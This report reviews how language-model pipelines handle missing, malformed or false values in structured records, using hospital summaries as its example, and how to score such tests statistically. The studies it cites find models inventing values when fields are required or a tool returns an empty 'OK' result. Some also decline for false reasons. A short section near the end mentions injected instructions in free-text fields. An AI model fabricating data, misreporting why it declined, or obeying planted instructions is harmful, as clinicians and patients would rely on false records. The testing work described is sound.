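*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when the output schema doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer. Usman gave thirteen models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and asked them to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the counts. The input and the question stayed the same across three output formats: ordinary prose, JSON in which every field allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence", and JSON with required fields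 and no such option.

The table shows how often seven of the models made up a reaction. Most figures come from 40 trials.

| Model | Prose (%) | JSON with an "unknown" option (%) | JSON with required fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
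| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The clearest case is GPT-5.5, which almost always recognised in prose that there was no evidence but invented a reaction every time the fields were required. A tester could not have predicted this from its prose results.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5 but much weaker for most of the other models. Seven of the nine open models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made up a reaction at least 88% of the time in prose, so the form could hardly make them worse.

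Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% with required fields because in all 40 trials it broke the format and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials. These replies avoid false data, but a program that expects JSON will treat them as errors, so the pipeline needs a way to pass them to a person.

Adding an "unknown" option worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but the nine open models still made up a reaction 60% to 100% of the time. Usman also ran five of the open models with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any text that doesn't fit the schema. In about 200 trials, these models never used the available "unknown" option for the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction. The same five had also made up reactions in at least 82% of the prose trials, so they may not have detected that the evidence was missing.

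Prompt instructions did not reliably fix the problem either. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. When fields were required, these instructions made no difference for four of the models, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials.

A second experiment is closer to a hospital record. It used 20 customer support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 again invented something in every ticket when the fields were required, but how often it did so depended on the field:

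- It chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 tickets. For example, it gave "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts.
- It made up complaints in 3 of the 20.
- It never made up a customer quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field.

"Frustrated" is a reasonable guess, but the form presents it as a fact. The three Claude models invented nothing in any format. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from general caution.

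A numeric weight and a ward code from a fixed list both resemble the sentiment field, because neither has room for a comment. A safer format for the damaged hospital record would separate each value from its status:

```
{
  "weight_kg": null,
  "weight_status": "missing",
  "ward": null,
  "ward_status": "not on list",
  "ward_as_recorded": "C9"
}
```

The program that receives this output must keep the null values rather than turn them back into zeros. The tester must also measure whether the model uses the status fields. *PhantomFill* is a preprint by one independent researcher who used invented inputs, and its results varied sharply between tasks. Sonnet made up the public's reaction in 90% of trials with required fields but never made up a customer's words.

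### Empty and malformed tool results

In some pipelines the model fetches the record itself by calling a tool, such as a program that searches the hospital's database. The call can appear to succeed but return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,024 test cases for this problem. Each asks for an exact value from a fictional system, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin result. The model has to call the tool, which always returns an unusable result.

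Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if the model gives an unsupported value without a warning, or if it declines for a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to account balances. The main results cover 688 cases in which the requested value was clearly within the tool's stated purpose. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, and prompted it to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

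| Tool result | Reported status | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3 |
| Value replaced by nonsense such as "#Zx!!" | OK | 23.3 |
| Outdated information or unavailable value | OK | 18.6 |
| Needed field absent | OK | 14.0 |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1 |
| Result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5 |
| Server error | Error | 0.0 |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0 |

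The overall rate was 14.10%, and every case occurred when a tool reported success. When a tool reported an error, the model relayed the error. A hospital database that returns "OK" with an empty weight field is therefore more dangerous than one that returns an error.

These figures overstate how often the model made up a number, because Sethi and colleagues also count responses that repeat the damaged text as if it were the answer, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". Those responses are misleading, but a reader can see that something is wrong. Counting them may explain why redacted and nonsense values, which give the model something to copy, had the highest rates. The count also includes answers that treat missing data as zero or "none", which are harder to notice.

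One extra sentence in the prompt required the model to write whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Like the status fields in the JSON example, the status line gives the model a place to report the gap. A program can also read it and stop the pipeline.

The benchmark contains only unusable tool results, so anyone who adopts this fix should test it on intact records too. The scores also warrant caution because a larger Gemini model labelled the responses and people checked only 30 of them.

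*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Between 6% and 26% of runs with faulty tool results ended in a confident fabrication. These fabrications occurred when the agent accepted bad data the first time it received it, before any retry, which is a reason to check a record before the model starts writing.

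### False values in a valid form

A corrupted value can also look normal. Kochelka and colleagues at Charles University tested whether models' text is less faithful to the input when the input contradicts their training data.

The test items are based on questions that native speakers wrote about Czech and Slovak topics, with the answers turned into triples. A triple is a fact written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Battle of White Mountain, date, 1620". Each item has one to nine triples. Of the 1,023 factual items, 912 also have a counterfactual version, with other real names and dates swapped in, and a fictional version, with made-up ones.

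Nine open-weight models turned each item into one or two sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

The main LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored faithfulness from 1 to 5. The table compares the 912 items that have all three versions.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
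| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Across all models, counterfactual input lowered scores by 0.049 points and fictional input by 0.030. Model size and language had much larger effects. The average score over all inputs was 4.87 in English but 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, where the small models scored 1.43.

When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts, the drop in score from counterfactual input was 0.177 points, more than three times as large. To decide which judge to trust, the researchers scored 540 texts by hand and used them to refine the judges' prompt. They then scored another 108 texts that they had not used to refine it. Kimi's agreement with the human scores was 0.71 out of 1 on both sets, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.56 on the first set to 0.35 on the second. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human scores but was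 too expensive to use on more than 100,000 texts.

Even the smaller figure may partly reflect bias in the judge, Kimi. On the hand-scored texts, Kimi's scores exceeded the human annotators' by 0.35 points for factual input but by only 0.16 for counterfactual input. This bias of 0.19 points towards factual input is about four times the effect that Kimi measured. It can't simply be subtracted from the overall result, because the hand-scored sample contains an unusually large share of difficult cases, but the real effect of false input could well be zero.

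The models may not have recognized that the input was false. When the researchers asked them to classify each item as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right only 54.2% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, and the small models barely did better than guessing. However, the large models' scores depended little on whether they had classified an item as false (4.92) or true (4.94).

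In one exception, Llama 4 Scout, which had restored the true date of the Battle of White Mountain, rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. The researchers count this as an error, since the task was to express the input as given, though a similar warning about an impossible date would be useful in a hospital summary.

The study suggests that if someone changes a patient's weight from 68 to 86 kg, or the ward from C2 to C1, a large model will usually copy the wrong value into the summary.

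The results don't show what happens when a value is missing, because every triple was complete. A model can copy a false date, but it must report, ignore or fill a blank. The study also can't show whether models report contradictions, because the judge's instructions give full marks to impossible time spans, such as "from 2000 to 1900", if the text repeats them exactly. A summary that repeated a discharge date earlier than the admission date would therefore score 5.

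In an earlier experiment, reported in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) also found that models can add facts whether or not the input is true. GPT-3.5 described 70 people from seven triples each, in factual, counterfactual and fictional versions. It added unsupported information to 12, 10 and 9 of the texts respectively, or about 15% overall. A common addition was that the person was "survived by" a relative. Axelsson and Skantze sorted the altered dates to reduce the number of people who died before they were born, which removed some of the contradictions that a corrupted-record test would need.

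### Reading the facts back from the text

Reverse extraction checks the text that a pipeline produces by turning it back into a record and comparing that record with the original, field by field. If a summary gives a patient's weight as 86 kg and the original record gives 68 kg, the weight fields don't match.

Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, had a language model write short clinical reports for 1,190 heart patients from records of 11 clinical values each, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. A language model then compared each report with the record and corrected any errors it found. The model then extracted the values from the corrected report, and they calculated the share of fields that matched the record.

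The average match was 94.61%, but only 539 records (45.3%) matched completely, so more than half of the reports had at least one apparent error even after correction. The published figures are consistent with 596 records having one mismatched field and 55 having two. The extraction may also cause mismatches, so reviewers would need to read some of the failed reports to find the cause.

The comparison treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.5. That is sensible for age or cholesterol, but too loose for small measurements. ST depression, one of the 11 fields, is a feature of a heart trace that often measures only a millimetre or two. A recorded value of 1.4 mm would match a reported 1.0 mm. If a hospital used the same rule for drug doses in milligrams, a dose of 0.5 mg would match 0.1 mg, a fivefold error. Each field needs its own tolerance, based on how precisely staff record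 it and how much an error matters.

The correction step had access to the original record, so the 94.61% applies to the corrected reports, not the model's first drafts. Because the extractor is a model, it can also make up a value that the report omits, especially if its own output form has required fields. If that value happens to match the record, the omission doesn't lower the score.

Reverse extraction also misses anything outside the chosen fields. In a sample report published by Maliha and Kabir, the model calls a blood pressure of 138 "slightly elevated", despite an instruction not to add medical assumptions. The report also describes chest pain of "type 4, indicative of typical angina". In the usual coding of this dataset, type 4 means no symptoms and typical angina is type 1. An extractor that reads "type 4" would return the correct code and miss the false description beside it.

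The heart dataset has no missing values, so the study doesn't test how the method handles gaps. Applied to the damaged hospital record, it would give these results:

| Text | Value read back | Original entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weight 72 kg" | 72 | Blank | Mismatch |
| "Weight not recorded" | None | Blank | Match |
| No mention of weight | None | Blank | Match |
| "The patient was underweight" | None | Blank | Match |
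| "Ward C2" | C2 | C9 | Mismatch |
| "Ward C9" | C9 | C9 | Match |

The method detects the invented weight and the silently repaired ward code. But it can't distinguish text that says a value is missing from text that doesn't mention the field, and it misses the invented claim that the patient was underweight. A tester could improve it by extracting the status of each field as well as its value, and by listing every statement in the text that doesn't correspond to a field.

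### Planting errors to test the checker

Corrupting the input tests the writer but doesn't show how well the checker works, because the tester can't control which errors the writer will make. To measure the checker, the tester plants known errors in otherwise correct output and counts how many the checker finds.

In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) corrupted summaries of Mozilla bug reports to train and test hallucination detectors. Each structured report lists the steps that reproduce the bug, what actually happens and what should happen. The researchers had a language model rewrite the reports as ordinary paragraphs and removed the poorer conversions. They then had a model alter one section in about half of the structured summaries by adding information, removing it or reordering the steps.

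The best detector, a trained version of the small model Ministral 3B, distinguished damaged from undamaged summaries in 89.8% of test cases, but its results varied widely by type of error.

| Planted error | Share correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Added information | 95.4 |
| Changed order | 88.8 |
| Removed information | 38.3 |

The detector can find an addition by checking the words in the summary against the source. To find a removal, it has to check the source for anything missing from the summary. It might catch an invented weight but miss an omitted warning about the blank.

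This weakness matters because omissions may be the more common error. In a preliminary study, Nirujan and colleagues had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 real bug reports, with instructions to invent nothing and to write "Not specified" for any missing section. Human annotators judged 47.9% of the sections incomplete and 12.3% fabricated. If the detector's rates applied to that mix, it would correctly identify only about half of the errors. The summaries were limited to 90 or 180 tokens, which probably caused some of the omissions. The instruction and the "Not specified" option did not stop this model from fabricating content.

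The planted errors may also be easier to detect than real ones. The detector was trained on errors from the same process that produced the test cases, so it could have learned patterns typical of the model that planted them. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test the detector on real errors that people have labelled.

Existing automatic measures cannot safely replace such a test. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) compared several with human ratings of sentences that models had written from Wikipedia tables. Two measures designed for tables correlated with the human ratings at only 0.12 and 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match. Llama 3.3 70B, used as a judge, reached 0.53. The tables were undamaged, so even the 0.53 doesn't measure how well a judge handles blanks or contradictions.

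A tester should measure the writer with the checker turned off, test the checker on planted errors, and then run both together on corrupted records. The combined run is necessary because the two may fail on the same cases. If the writer invents a weight for 10% of blank records and the checker catches 90% of planted weights, independent failures would leave an undetected invented weight in 1% of blank records. The real figure could be much higher if both stages use the same model and it tends to accept its own guesses.

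### Corruptions that these experiments leave out

None of these experiments injects missing values, invalid categories, format errors and logical inconsistencies into records and then has a model write text from them.

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) is the nearest clinical example, though it corrupts free text rather than records. The study added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, and deleted words. Three models classified the sentiment of short messages, identified diseases from medical abstracts, or answered questions about clinical notes. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons, and deleting words did the most harm. But the scores for written answers measure similarity to a reference answer, so they can't show whether a model made up information to replace what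 was deleted.

| Study | Damage to the input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Usman | Missing replies or call transcripts | Prose or a completed form |
| Sethi and colleagues | Missing, malformed or outdated tool results | Short answer |
| Kochelka and colleagues | False values in a valid form | One or two sentences |
| Maliha and Kabir | None | Clinical report |
| Joshi | Typing errors, sound-alike words and deleted words | Category or short answer |

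None of the five studies includes invalid categories or tests whether a model reports a contradiction in the text it writes. A hospital could fill these gaps by making five versions of each record, one clean and one for each type of corruption. It would use the same summary request for every version and save the output of each stage.

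## How to score the tests and read the results

A tester first has to label each output. The scoring sheet below gives one label to each damaged field in the output.

| Label | What the output does | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Names the missing or conflicting value and puts nothing in its place | Damaged records |
| Correct disclosed repair | Gives the right value and says how the model got it | Recoverable records |
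| Silent repair | Gives a replacement that the data supports, without saying so | Recoverable records |
| Omission | Leaves out both the field and the damage | Damaged records |
| Invention | States a value that the data does not support | Damaged records |
| Other failure | Copies the damaged value without comment, miscalculates, or returns nothing usable | Damaged records |
| False alarm | Reports an error that is not there | Intact records |

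Some silent repairs are also inventions, such as replacing the unknown ward code C9 with C2. The sheet lists these as inventions, because an unsupported value is the more serious fault. The silent-repair row therefore contains only replacements that the data supports.

The tester should score each type of corruption separately and also count invented details in summaries of intact records. If 5% of summaries of damaged records contain an invented detail, and 3% of summaries of intact records do too, the damage accounts for only about two of those five percentage points.

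### Two pipelines with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital tests two pipelines on 100 intact records and 100 records with a blank discharge date. The admission date and length of stay determine the missing date in 60 of the incomplete records, but nothing determines it in the other 40. These made-up results show how the pipelines might differ.

| Result | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
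| Reports the gap, date not recoverable (of 40) | 35 | 5 |
| Reports the gap, date recoverable (of 60) | 35 | 0 |
| Correct disclosed repair (of 60) | 25 | 5 |
| Silent repair (of 60) | 0 | 50 |
| Omission (of 100) | 5 | 0 |
| Invention (of 100) | 0 | 35 |
| Other failure (of 100) | 0 | 5 |
| False alarm (of 100 intact records) | 8 | 1 |

An ordinary accuracy score counts the right date as correct when there is one, and an abstention as correct when there isn't. Pipelines A and B both score 60% on 100 records. Pipeline A gets 25 dates and 35 abstentions right, and Pipeline B gets 55 dates and 5 abstentions right.

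Pipeline A is too cautious. Staff have to look up 35 dates that it could have calculated, and it queries 8 sound records. Pipeline B saves them that work, but it produces 90 discharge dates with no warning. Of these, 35 are invented and 5 are miscalculated, and staff can't tell them from the 50 correct ones without checking all 90.

A single score could distinguish the two pipelines if it weighted each label, as Shi and colleagues do when they give half credit for a partial refusal. But the right weights depend on how the output is used. An invented discharge date might do little harm in a rough count of occupied beds and a great deal in a letter to the patient's doctor. If the tester publishes the rate for each label, each operator can apply its own weights.

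### Three ways to measure the loss from damage

When each question has one correct answer, testers usually report one of three figures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on clean tables and then on damaged copies of them.

| | Right on damaged table | Wrong on damaged table |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean table | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong on clean table | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy on damaged data is 65%, because 60 + 5 answers are right. This is the most useful figure for someone whose tables all have this kind of damage, but it doesn't separate errors caused by the damage from ordinary mistakes.

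The ratio of damaged to clean accuracy is 65 / 80, or about 81%. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* calls this ratio robustness and uses it to compare models whose clean accuracy differs. The ratio uses only totals, so the five questions that the model got right only on the damaged table offset five that it got right only on the clean table.

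The failure rate on questions the model solved when clean is 20 / 80, or 25%. This figure isolates the effect of damage best of the three, and Shi and colleagues use it for changes that leave the answer intact. But it scores each model on its own set of questions. A strong model that solves 90 clean questions is scored on damaged versions of some hard ones, while a weak model that solves only the 40 easiest is not. The strong model could therefore have a higher failure rate even if it did better on every question. Comparing the two models only on the questions both solved when clean avoids this problem.

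Some of the 20 losses may also be due to chance. Running the clean tables twice shows how many answers change without any damage. If 5% of the answers that were right the first time are wrong the second time, a failure rate of 25% on damaged tables overstates the effect of the damage.

A tester who publishes all four numbers from the table lets readers calculate any of these figures.

### How the ratio can mislead

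The ratio of accuracy on damaged tables to accuracy on clean tables can favor the worse input format. In the tabular-distortion study, GPT-5.4 without code got 60.87% of damaged tables right when it received them as text and 58.30% when it received them as images. Text was also better for clean tables, by 81.42% to 70.36%. Yet the ratio was 74.76% for text and 82.86% for images, so anyone who chose the format by the ratio would pick images and get more wrong answers on both clean and damaged tables.

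The ratio can also fall when training improves a model. The Microsoft researchers trained two small models to repair damaged tables, with these results.

| Measure (%) | Gemma 3 4B, before | Gemma 3 4B, after | Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | Qwen2.5 1.5B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 32.61 | 55.87 | 26.09 | 31.52 |
| Damaged accuracy | 30.43 | 39.13 | 18.48 | 23.26 |
| Ratio | 93.31 | 70.04 | 70.83 | 73.79 |

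Training improved Gemma more than Qwen on both damaged tables (8.70 points against 4.78) and clean tables (23.26 against 5.43). But Gemma's ratio fell by more than 23 points because of its large gain on clean tables, while Qwen's ratio rose. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that training harmed Gemma and helped Qwen.

The ratio before training is high mostly because Gemma failed about two thirds of the questions on clean tables. Damaging a table can do little to lower the score on questions the model already gets wrong. The ratio also doesn't mean that Gemma kept 93% of its correct answers, because the questions it got right on damaged tables may not be the ones it got right on clean tables.

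The fall in the ratio is useful to a researcher deciding what to work on next. The gap between clean and damaged accuracy grew from about 2 points to about 17, so the trained model has much more to gain from better handling of damage. A user choosing between the two versions should still take the trained one.

The gain is uncertain. The published percentages fit a test set of 92 damaged questions, so a gain of 8.70 points is 8 questions. The "before" figures come from a single run, while the "after" figures are averages over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.99 points for damaged tables. Gemma also got worse at some repairs, such as vertical shifts, where its accuracy fell from 66.67% to 33.33%, a loss of two questions out of only about six.

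### No inventions in 50 trials

A pipeline that invents nothing in 50 trials can still have an invention rate of about 6%. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no inventions is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05

which gives *p* = 0.058. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A quick approximation, known as the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of trials, and 3 / 50 is 6%.

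| Trials without an invention | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At 6%, a hospital that processes 1,000 records with a blank weight each month would get about 60 invented weights.

The calculation needs 50 independent trials. Running one record 50 times shows only how the model treats that record. Ten versions of each of five records make 50 trials. But if the model always treats versions of the same record alike, the test has only five independent results, and the upper limit is about 45%.

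### Weighting errors by how often they occur

Most tests contain far more damaged records than a real database does, and the types of damage appear in different proportions. To estimate how many inventions a pipeline will produce on a real database, the tester has to multiply the invention rate for each type of damage by how often that type occurs there, then add the results.

Suppose 4% of a hospital's records have a blank field, 0.5% have two fields that conflict, and no record has both. In tests, the pipeline invents something in 10% of records with blanks and 90% of those with conflicts.

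| Damage | Share of records | Invention rate | Inventions as share of all records | Inventions per 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 4% | 10% | 0.40% | 400 |
| Conflict | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% | 450 |

The conflicts cause more inventions even though blanks are eight times as common, so a hospital that ranked the faults by frequency alone would work on the wrong one first.

The total is 0.85% of records. With the hospital's own mix of blanks and conflicts, the pipeline invents something in about 19% of damaged records. A test set with equal numbers of each would give an invention rate of 50%, which is correct for that set but doesn't describe this hospital's damaged records.

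The order depends on how often conflicts occur, which is hard to measure. If they occurred in 0.4% of records instead of 0.5%, they would cause errors in 0.36% of records, and blanks would be the larger problem. A program can count blanks exactly, but finding conflicts requires someone to write a rule for each kind or read a sample of records. Rare faults need a large sample. In 1,000 records, a hospital would expect to find only five conflicts and could easily find two or nine by chance. The hospital should therefore repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible rates.

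### When most alarms are false

The same weighting matters for a program or model that checks records for errors. Suppose 2% of records are faulty, and the checker detects 90% of faulty records but also raises an alarm on 5% of sound ones. In 10,000 records:

- 200 are faulty, and the checker flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 are sound, and it flags 490 of them.

The checker raises 670 alarms, and 180 of them (about 27%) are correct. Staff who investigate the alarms will find nothing wrong nearly three times out of four, and may start to ignore them.

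On a test set in which half the records were faulty, about 95% of the same checker's alarms would be right, because the set would contain far fewer sound records on which the checker could raise a false alarm.

Cutting false alarms helps much more here than improving detection. With perfect detection and the same 5% false-alarm rate, 29% of alarms would be correct. With 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 65% would be.

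A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as rows or tables, because a checker that wrongly flags 1% of rows will flag at least one row in most tables of 100 rows. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues with five shuffled readings, MiniMax-M2.5 reported at least one row in 3 of the 13 tables that had no error relevant to the question, while Qwen Plus and GLM-4.5-Air each did so in 10. This comparison is imprecise because, with only 13 tables, MiniMax's true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%.

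### Paired comparisons

A tester comparing two pipelines should give both the same corrupted records and compare the results record by record. Some records are hard for both pipelines, and comparing in pairs removes much of the variation this causes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. If *A* and *B* are the scores of two systems on the same question, then

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

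The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two systems tend to succeed on the same questions. The stronger this tendency, the smaller the uncertainty in the difference.

Suppose Pipeline A handles 280 of 400 damaged records correctly and Pipeline B handles 304, a difference of 6 points. If the tester treats the results as two separate samples, the 95% margin of error is 6.1 points, so there might be no difference. But the tester can also use the same data to compare the pipelines record by record. If the pipelines disagree on only 40 records, with B right on 32 and A right on 8, the margin shrinks to 3.0 points, and B is clearly better.

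The same method applies to one pipeline before and after damage, because each corrupted record has a clean original.

### Repeated runs

Chance affects a score through the tester's choice of records and through the model, which can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. In paired comparisons across many benchmarks and model pairs, prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging several answers to each question can make a comparison much more precise.

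One of Wang's examples is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs have diminishing returns when the tester wants to know how one pipeline would do on new records. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

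Some testers try to remove prediction noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the low setting, because it can change the average score and increase the variation between questions. It is particularly risky in a test for inventions. Suppose a model invents a weight in 30% of runs on a record that lacks one, and reports the gap in the other 70%. At temperature zero it might report the gap every time, so the test would find no inventions. The hospital would still get them if its pipeline ran at a higher temperature.

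### Several versions of one record

Testers often make several damaged versions of each record. This is efficient, but a model that misreads a record's layout will probably fail on every version of it. Statisticians call these related versions a cluster, and treating them as independent makes a result look more precise than it is.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on existing benchmarks. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in the average) was about three times as large as the naive one. In RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The size of the correction depends on how similar the results within a cluster are.

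A standard approximation for clusters of equal size is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of versions of each record and *r* is the correlation between results for the same record. With 50 records in five versions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 250 trials carry about as much information as 83 independent ones.

Confidence intervals for such data are usually calculated by resampling whole clusters. A program draws source records at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original test. Each draw includes all of the record's versions. The program then recalculates the score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Zhang and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their question-answering results, using the source table as the cluster. Their 313 cases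 come from only 27 tables, so treating each case as independent would have overstated the evidence.

The same principle applies when the variation is in the question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models with several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions. It also cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

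### Checking the judge within each condition

A language model judge can mislabel outputs more often for some types of damage than for others. If it does, the test will show a false difference between the types or hide a real one. Good overall agreement with human labels doesn't rule this out, as Kochelka and colleagues found when one judge made the effect of false input look more than three times as large as another did.

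Suppose a judge labels 30% of the outputs as inventions, both for blank fields and for conflicts. People then check a sample of each.

| | Blank fields | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that the judge labels as inventions | 30% | 30% |
| Real inventions that it catches | 95% | 60% |
| Sound outputs that it mislabels as inventions | 5% | 5% |
| Estimated true invention rate | 28% | 45% |

The estimates come from this formula:

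true rate = (judged rate − mislabelled share) / (caught share − mislabelled share)

For conflicts, this is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 0.45. The two types of damage looked equally serious, but conflicts caused far more inventions. A low catch rate for conflicts is plausible because the stated value often appears in the record.

The correction adds uncertainty. If the human sample for conflicts contained 20 real inventions and the judge caught 12, the judge's 60% catch rate would have a margin of error of about 21 points. People therefore need to read enough outputs in each condition, including ones the judge passed, because those contain the inventions it missed.

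The judge needs the damaged record and the expected response, but usually not the record's experimental group. When Kochelka and colleagues told DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview whether each input was factual, counterfactual or fictional, its scores rose by 0.148 points on the five-point scale and agreed less with the human scores. Human annotators should also work without seeing the group labels or the judge's verdict.

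### What a result supports

A hospital that tests its pipeline on blank weights might conclude that the pipeline is robust to bad data. The test supports a much narrower claim, for example:

"In October 2026, using the current prompt and model version, the pipeline processed 300 randomly chosen hospital stays with the weight removed and did not invent a weight for any of them. At 95% confidence, it invents a weight for fewer than 1% of such records."

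This claim covers one field and one operator, in records with only one damaged field. It doesn't cover blank allergy lists, which a model might treat very differently by writing "no known allergies".

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The trade publication ExecutiveGov explains that the first is performance on a fixed set of questions, and the second is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. The 300 results are direct observations of those 300 stays. The 1% limit is an estimate for all the hospital's stays, and it holds only because the hospital chose the 300 at random. No confidence interval covers a type of damage that the test left out.

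Zhang and colleagues note that the names they used to call the models through providers' interfaces do not identify exact versions. A provider can change the model behind a name, so the operator should record the date of every test. The operator should also repeat a small fixed set of cases regularly and after any change to the prompt, the parser or the output format.

To show that a pipeline is robust, the tester has to state the largest acceptable loss in accuracy in advance and then show that the whole 95% interval stays within it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such tests. A common mistake is to call a pipeline robust because a test found no significant difference between clean and damaged records. Suppose a pipeline gets 160 of 200 clean records right and 154 of the damaged versions, with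 14 records getting worse and 8 getting better. The loss is 3 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 1.6. This result is compatible with no effect, but also with a loss that the hospital might consider unacceptable. With a limit of 5 points, the test would fail to show robustness because the interval includes losses above that limit.

### Natural errors, combined errors and attacks

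Results for planted errors may not hold for natural ones, and even generators trained on real mistakes reproduce them imperfectly. Many databases keep a history of changes, which can be used for a partial check. If a clerk corrected a discharge date last month, the old and new entries form a pair of damaged and clean records. A hospital could run a few hundred such pairs through the pipeline and compare the rates with those for planted errors. If the natural errors cause many more inventions, the operators used to plant errors are failing to reproduce some feature of real ones. The check covers only errors that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to detect than the rest.

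Results for single errors also don't show how a pipeline handles several at once. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* tested only one distortion per table and lists this as a limitation. Multiplying the success rates for single errors assumes that the failures are unrelated and that each error is as easy to handle as it was alone. Under those assumptions, a pipeline that handles 90% of blanks and 80% of conflicts would handle 72% of records with both. The real figure could be far lower if one error removes the evidence needed to repair the other.

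Planted errors are even less useful for predicting how a pipeline will handle a deliberate attack. A random test measures how often the pipeline fails, while an attacker looks for the cases in which it fails. If a harmless-looking change to a record causes a false summary 1% of the time, the pipeline would score 99% on a random test. But an attacker who could try 300 independent variations would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then reuse it.

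Such searches already exist for tables. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Dong and colleagues (2026) that reorders rows and columns, without changing the data, to find arrangements that spoil a model's answer. An attacker could also write instructions to the model in a free-text field, such as a note telling it to report a normal weight. The four types of corruption don't cover this, so a pipeline that reads text from strangers needs separate security testing.

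### The European robustness requirement

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that can arise inside the system or in its environment, including through its interaction with people or other systems. A hospital database that sends a contradictory record to a model would seem to fit this description. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. One such plan would be to send a record to a member of staff when its fields conflict.

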